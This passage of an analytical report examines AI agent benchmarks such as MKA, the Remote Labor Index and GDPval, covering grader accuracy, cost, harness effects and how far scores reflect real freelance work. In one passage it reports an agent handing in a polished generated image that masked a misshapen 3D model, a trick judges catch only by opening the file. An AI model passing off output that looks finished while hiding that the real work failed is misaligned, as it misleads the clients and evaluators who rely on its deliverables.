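where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The grader's scores for whole files also followed the experts' closely, with a correlation of 0.966.

When the grader wrongly passed something, it was often too lenient in a borderline case. For example, it might give credit because the right value appeared somewhere in a report, even though the report's final answer was different. It also accepted content that lacked a required label. When it wrongly failed something, it often required exact wording where the experts accepted an equivalent. It also judged some interactive pages from their code without running them, but this affects only a small part of the benchmark because just eight of MKA's 200 tasks require a web app.

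A rough calculation shows what these errors do to a score. If an agent really meets a share p of the criteria, the grader will report about

0.979p + 0.071(1 − p).

Claude Fable 5.2's reported climb score of 56.6% would then correspond to a true score of about 54.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's 50.2% to about 47.5%. The grader would have raised both scores by two to three points without changing the models' order. This assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for both models and also apply to the climb criteria, which the study doesn't establish.

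The climb criteria could well be different. If the grader tends to wrongly mark a criterion as failed, the earlier models will have failed it too, so it will be in the climb set. Newer models may then lose marks on it for the same reason.

Using an OpenAI model to grade another OpenAI model is also a possible conflict of interest. Singh and colleagues see no sign of favouritism, because GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models they tested. That is reassuring, but Astra might have scored even lower with a different grader. The grader's error rate for each model would be better evidence.

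### What the grader study leaves open

The study covered only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, which make up about 52% of all the criteria in MKA. The remaining low-weight criteria carry about 28% of the total weight. Many of them concern formatting, which a grader has to judge visually, so agreement may be lower on them.

The researchers also removed some of the easy passes from high-scoring files to balance passes and fails better. The overall agreement of 96.2% therefore depends partly on which criteria they kept. The separate rates for wrongful passes and wrongful fails are more useful because they depend less on that balance.

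The grader isn't given the input files, but it doesn't have to solve the task again because each criterion states the expected value. The experts did see the input files and still usually agreed with the grader, which suggests that the criteria contain enough information to be marked without the inputs. But, as in AA-Briefcase, the grader can't judge anything that no criterion covers, such as an invented figure or a misquoted contract. The experts' agreement doesn't show whether the grader misses such errors, because the experts marked the same criteria.

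In the main results, each model attempted each task once and the grader marked each file once. Random grading mistakes probably have little effect on the overall scores. If the grader made independent mistakes on 3.8% of criteria, the rate found in the study, a typical file's score would vary by roughly two to three percentage points, but the average over 200 tasks would vary by about 0.2 points. A mistake that affects many criteria at once, such as failing to open a slide deck properly, would matter more. The published confidence intervals don't account for grading mistakes.

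### Grading sound and video

Many tasks about recordings don't require the agent to produce one. In *MMTB*, the agent may have to submit the name of the best take, a list of timestamps, a table or a set of edits. A program can compare these with the correct answer fairly easily, even when the agent had to listen carefully to find it.

An edited clip is harder to grade. A program can measure its length, picture size and loudness, or find when the speech starts, but these measurements may not show whether the clip is good. One *MMTB* task is to reduce a constant hum in a recording. A program can measure how much hum is left, but an agent might remove the hum by cutting all the low frequencies, which would make the speaker's voice sound thin. A checker would detect this only if its author had thought to measure the voice too.

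*MMTB* accepted a task only after confirming that a reference solution passed its checker and that an agent that did nothing failed. This is a sensible way to find a broken checker, but it doesn't show whether the checker would reject a bad edit that has the right measurements.

TOBench may transcribe an agent's audio before grading it. A transcript shows whether a narration contains the right words, but not whether the voice is flat or there is a click between two sentences. Transcription can also hide a mispronunciation by spelling the name correctly, or misspell a name that the narrator pronounced correctly.

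The same problem affects video if the grader looks only at still frames. Each frame can look fine even if the picture jumps at every cut or the speaker's lips don't match the sound. To find these faults, a grader has to watch the clip with sound or take measurements designed to detect them.

Pi3AI acknowledges that its grading programs can miss subtle failures and that its model judges may be biased. The MKA study can't resolve these concerns for sound or video, because its tasks don't call for such files. For a narrated video or a piece of music, the safest check is still to have a person play the file.

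### How far experts agree on which file is better

GDPval is expensive because it relies on human experts. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each of the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so one person making them all separately would need about a year of full-time work to test one model.

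GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, far below the 99.8% in the MKA study. But the MKA experts had much easier questions, such as whether a report gave the right total. GDPval's experts had to decide which of two reports was better overall, and one may have cared more about a small error while another preferred the clearer layout. Because of this disagreement, a single expert's choice is weak evidence about a file. The average over many comparisons is more reliable.

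Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to make these comparisons, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time. That is only five points below the agreement between experts, but the starting point matters. Two graders who chose between two files by tossing a coin would agree half the time. Measured from there, the experts were 21 points better than chance and the automatic grader was 16 points better. (Ties would change the exact figures.)

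An automatic grader can also agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other, yet make different kinds of mistake. If experts disagree because their tastes vary, much of the disagreement averages out over many files, but a grader's consistent preference for longer reports would not. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider their grader a full substitute for experts, and they don't provide automatic grades for all 220 tasks.

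The human comparisons may also be biased, because they weren't completely blind. The researchers removed model names from the file names but didn't change the contents. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. An expert who recognised a model could have let their opinion of it affect the ranking.

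## How well do agents do now, and how far does that carry over to real work?

In November 2026, the best agent met a little over half of MKA's climb criteria, and the same model matched or beat a paid freelancer on about four projects in ten. A year earlier, the best agent matched or beat the freelancer on one project in forty. These tests are much closer to paid work than a question about a chart is, but in most of them someone else has already defined the job and gathered the files.

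### A close ranking at very different prices

Singh and colleagues ran four leading models on MKA in the same harness, with the same tools and limits.

| November 2026 | Climb criteria | All criteria | Routine criteria | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.6% ± 3.6 | 73.3% | 95.7% | $35.28 | 83 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.3% ± 3.2 | 71.9% | 96.4% | $5.63 | 29 minutes |
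| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.0% ± 3.5 | 71.0% | 95.8% | $10.29 | 34 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2% ± 3.3 | 69.3% | 95.2% | $6.03 | 19 minutes |

The top three models are statistically tied. Fable 5.2 leads Carbon by 2.2 points on the climb criteria, but the 95% confidence interval for that lead is −0.9 to 5.5. Carbon's 4.1-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is probably real (1.0 to 7.1), even though the two models' separate ranges in the table overlap. Comparing them task by task is more precise because a hard task lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference.

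The scores above 95% are on the routine criteria, the ones that all four models on an earlier panel passed reliably. Newer models should therefore pass nearly all of them. The scores don't mean that an agent can do 95% of routine office work.

Fable 5.2 costs about six times as much per task as Carbon, mainly because it works for longer. It took 129 turns per task on average, compared with Carbon's 47, and the model has to process the growing record again at every turn, which came to about 40 million input tokens per task. At the list price of $8 per million tokens in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, this input would have cost about $321. The actual total was about $35 per task, including about $15 for the 379,000 tokens that the model wrote. The input cost much less than the list price because the service had stored most of the repeated text, which costs only $0.20 per million tokens to read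 again.

GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens as Carbon but still cost slightly more, because its price per token is higher.

Either price may be small next to the cost of checking the work. Fable 5.2 costs about $30 more than Carbon, which is half an hour's pay for a checker who earns $60 an hour. Fable would be worth the extra money if its file saved that much checking, but its two-point lead is weak evidence that it would, since the lead may be due to chance.

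Artificial Analysis runs the public leaderboard, which covers more models. At its launch on 10 November, GPT-6.1 Sol was within ten points of Fable 5.2 and cost only $1.11 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol is at a small disadvantage because it was on the panel that Singh and colleagues used to choose the climb criteria. Every criterion it regularly failed is in the climb set, while some that Fable 5.2 fails are not.

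Different models lead in different industries on the leaderboard. Fable 5.2 leads or shares the lead in five of the ten, including engineering and finance. Claude Opus 5.5 leads in construction and education, Carbon in healthcare, Gemini 4 Argon in science, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in law and government. Each industry has only 20 tasks, so the margin of error grows from 3.6 points on the whole benchmark to roughly 11 points for a single industry, which is too wide for a hospital to choose Carbon on this evidence alone.

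Tasks whose output is a Word document or plain text are the hardest, and no model scores above 52% on them. Plain text needs almost no layout, so the plain-text tasks are probably hard because of their content.

### Freelance projects with a human to beat

The Remote Labor Index instead tests whether a client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from paid freelance jobs. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

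The work includes 3D models, architecture, animation, sound, data analysis and web apps. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows three examples:

- From a picture of an engagement ring with a table of its measurements, the agent has to make a 3D model and realistic images of the ring with a different cut of stone.
- From one voice recording, it has to make an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a tree-care company.
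- From a scanned floor plan and 11 other files, it has to draw a clean plan with dimensions, suggest furniture layouts and produce images of a redesigned bathroom.

Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Agent's model or system | Results published | Automation rate | Projects passed |
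|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

(The last column is calculated from the percentages, assuming 240 projects.)

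Agents no longer perform "near the floor", as Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) described them in the original paper. The rate has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, and more than half of that rise, in percentage points, came between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. With 240 projects, Fable 5.2's score has a margin of error of about six points, so its lead over the other models isn't due to chance.

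On MKA, by contrast, Fable 5.2 is only 3.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The scoring rules may partly explain the smaller gap. MKA gives partial credit, so a slightly better animation would earn a few more marks. In the Remote Labor Index, the same improvement could turn a rejected project into an accepted one. The two benchmarks also differ in their harnesses and the kinds of work they contain.

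Scale Labs reports why judges rejected the work of early agents. The work was of poor quality in 45.6% of the failures, for example because a drawing looked childish. It was incomplete in 35.7%, often because a video was cut short or files were missing. Corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files were involved in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. The percentages add up to more than 100%, so some projects failed for several reasons. These figures describe 2025 agents such as Manus and GPT-5, and the proportions may have changed since.

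Newer agents' failed work looks more convincing. GPT-5.5's bathroom image looked good, but the agent had made it with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety thought a client would have rejected Fable 5's work on all three example projects.

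A judge has to open the 3D file to notice a trick like the bathroom image, and automatic judges are still bad at this. Center for AI Safety researchers built an automatic judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, two to three times the rates from human judges, although it ranked the models in nearly the right order. In the table that reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, Anthropic doesn't say who judged the projects.

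Scale Labs reports that human judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this figure apparently comes from the early tests, when almost every project failed. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.95), so the figure is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems. The agreement rate for Fable 5.2's work would be more useful, since many more of those decisions should be close.

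The agents tested in July had success rates that stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took professionals more hours. They failed to transcribe a piece of music, which can be quick for a skilled person, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. So agents won't necessarily take over a freelancer's small jobs first.

### How much of a score belongs to the harness?

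Some of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores comes from better harnesses. In the first tests, each project had a budget of $30, and an agent worked either through a command line or with a mouse and keyboard. By July 2026, agents had both, on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. They had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

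The July setup also included a second agent that reviewed each piece of work like a demanding client and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety says this improved the results, but it gives no scores for the setup without the reviewer. It also reports no July results for older models in the new setup, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from the models rather than the new setup.

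DataSpace provides a cleaner comparison because Li and colleagues ran the same model, MiMo-V2.5, in five harnesses on all 410 tasks, with a 30-minute limit per task.

| Harness, with MiMo-V2.5 (July 2026) | Tasks solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Build | 190 | 46.3% |
| Claude Code | 183 | 44.6% |
| DataSpace-Agent | 161 | 39.3% |
| Codex | 143 | 34.9% |
| Smolagents | 127 | 31.0% |

MiMo-V2.5 solved 63 more tasks in the Grok Build harness than in Smolagents. That 15.4-point gap is larger than the 11.2-point gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol in DataSpace-Agent. The choice of model still mattered more overall, since the best and worst of the six models in DataSpace-Agent were 37.8 points apart.

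The experiment doesn't show which features of a harness help, because each harness kept its own way of planning, using tools and managing memory. The harnesses may also have had different limits on tool actions. Li and colleagues set no common limit for the five, and DataSpace-Agent's result is the same as in the comparison of models, where it could take at most 50 actions.

A fuller harness also helped a stronger model, GPT-5.5, which gained 13.5 points in the AGORA test of document search. Stronger models might still depend less on their harness than MiMo-V2.5, which came only fourth among the six models.

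MKA's minimal harness gives every model the same tools, which makes it good for comparing models, but a model could do better in a product its maker has designed around it. The Remote Labor Index instead uses the harness judged strongest for each family of models. This gives a better idea of what a customer could get, but if a Claude agent beats a GPT agent, the reason could be the harness, Claude Code, rather than the model.

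### Which files the scores cover

The benchmarks contain very different kinds of file, so a high score on one can be irrelevant to work that another covers.

| Benchmark | Documents, data and pictures | Recordings | What the agent hands in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MKA | PDFs, images, office files, maps | None | Mostly reports, slides and workbooks |
| DataSpace | CSV, JSON, databases, Markdown, PDFs | Generated videos | One table |
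| MMTB | Few | Sound and video | Clips, subtitles, lists and other files |
| TOBench | Office files and photographs | Some sound and video | Slides, documents, clips |
| GDPval | Office files, photographs, CAD | Some sound and video | Professional work of many kinds |
| HippoCamp | Documents and personal photographs | Sound and video | A text answer |
| FieldWorkArena | Manuals and pictures | Camera footage | Answers and reports |
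| Remote Labor Index | Documents, images, 3D and CAD files | Sound and video | Designs, 3D models, videos, sound, reports |

MKA is a good guide to work with drawings, charts and scans, but none of its 1,459 input files is a sound or video file, and no task produces an edited clip. Its scores therefore don't show how well an agent can follow a recorded meeting or check camera footage. The Remote Labor Index is more useful for judging film editing, but its headline figure of 41.3% covers every kind of project, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 does as well on video as on written reports.

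Tests that include recordings mostly use short ones. DataSpace's videos last between 39 and 158 seconds, and the median MMTB task has 80 seconds of recording. Sampled at one frame per second, a two-minute video has 120 frames, and an agent can look at all of them. An interview editor may start with three hours of raw footage, and an agent doing that job would have to decide which parts to examine closely. Agents did worse on the longer MMTB tasks, so results from short clips probably overstate how well agents would do this kind of work.

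DataSpace's generated videos are also easier to follow than real footage because the voice is synthetic, with no mumbling, interruptions or unfinished explanations. The Remote Labor Index has more natural material because it comes from real commissions, although the researchers replaced personal details with invented ones.

### What a finished brief leaves out

In MKA, a single prompt describes the situation, the requirements and the file to produce, and the agent then works without human help. Freelancers seldom work this way. A designer might send a client two sketches of the ring and ask which one to develop. If the client disliked the prongs, the designer could change them before making the final images.

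The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require direct contact with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and projects that depend on physical work or results over a long period. Its projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The 41.3% is therefore a share of the projects in the benchmark, not of everything that freelancers do.

Because agents can't ask questions during the test, their scores could be too low or too high as a guide to real work. An agent that guessed wrongly about an unclear instruction might have succeeded if it could have asked one question. But the test also gives the agent a complete brief, which removes a hard part of many jobs, finding out what the client wants.

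In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expect agents to become more useful as scores on these benchmarks rise, but they argue that even high scores wouldn't show that agents could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

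We also don't know how high a person would score. Singh and colleagues don't report how a second expert would do on MKA's rubric. A competent engineer with the same time limit might get 95%, or might get 80% because people interpret some of the requirements differently. TOBench reports a human score of 94%, but with too little detail to settle the question for that benchmark.

The Remote Labor Index compares agents' work only with that of the person who did the original job. If a second freelancer attempted the same projects, judges would probably prefer the original work some of the time. The second freelancer's automation rate would then be below 100%, perhaps well below it for logos and animations, where tastes differ. Without measuring that rate, nobody can tell how far 41.3% is from ordinary professional performance.

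The number of attempts matters too. With one run per task, MKA's average over 200 tasks is probably fairly stable, but a single run can hide how reliable an agent is on one job. Suppose that two agents each score 40%. One always succeeds on the same 40% of projects, while the other has a 40% chance on every project. With three attempts per project, they differ a great deal:

| | Succeeds at least once | Succeeds every time |
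|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on the same projects | 40% | 40% |
| Has a 40% chance on every project | 78% | 6% |

A client could learn which jobs to give to the first agent. The second agent would be useful only if the client could easily recognise a good result and rerun the agent after a bad one. For a folder of legal documents, checking the result could take nearly as long as doing the work.

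Like MKA, the Remote Labor Index keeps most of its tasks private so that models can't learn the answers during training. It has published ten projects. Li and colleagues have put DataSpace online, so other researchers can check the answers and repeat the tests, but later models may also have trained on the tasks.

Scale Labs says that the Remote Labor Index scores use only the 230 private projects, but the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, so the scores seem to include the ten public examples too. Those ten can't have had much effect, because they account for at most 4.2 percentage points of a score.

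### Are the scores too low or too high?

Many published scores probably understate what agents can do. MMTB stops an agent after ten minutes and DataSpace after 30, although few offices need an answer that quickly. MKA allows eight hours but gives agents only four tools, and its climb score leaves out work that earlier models could already do. Fable 5.2's climb score was 56.6%, but it met 73.3% of all the criteria by weight, which better summarizes its work on these tasks.

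A customer may also be satisfied with less than the benchmarks require. In the Remote Labor Index, an agent's work counts only if it is at least as good as the professional's, but a small business with no budget for a designer might happily use a plainer logo if it cost $5. Agents aren't always that cheap, though. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, not far below the median of $200 for a person's work.

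MKA scores may also overstate how well agents would do in real work, because an expert collected the input files for each task (the median task has six). In an ordinary job, the right drawing might be in a colleague's email, or the folder might hold an old version that everyone on the team knows to ignore. Agents already have trouble with conflicting versions when testers plant them.

Explicit rubrics also make the work look easier to judge than it is. A manager who receives a report has no list of what it must contain. If an agent met 73% of the criteria, the manager would still have to work out which parts were wrong.

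No single correction would suit every benchmark, because time limits and weak tools explain many failures in MMTB but fewer in the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, professional software and a second agent to review its work, and it still failed on 84% of the projects. With those resources in place, a better model apparently helped most.

Tests inside a real workplace give another reason for caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on everyday tasks of Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of general capabilities. This is one employer with its own standards, but Fable 5.2 is the same model that matched freelancers on 41.3% of their projects. Giving a model everything an employee knows about what colleagues need is harder than buying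 more computing time or a better harness.

The freelance market is also changing while the benchmark's projects stay the same. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found shifts in the services clients request, new combinations of skills, and larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. If clients increasingly use agents for the easier jobs and hire people for the rest, an agent could pass more of the 2025 projects without being able to do the same share of the work clients pay for now.
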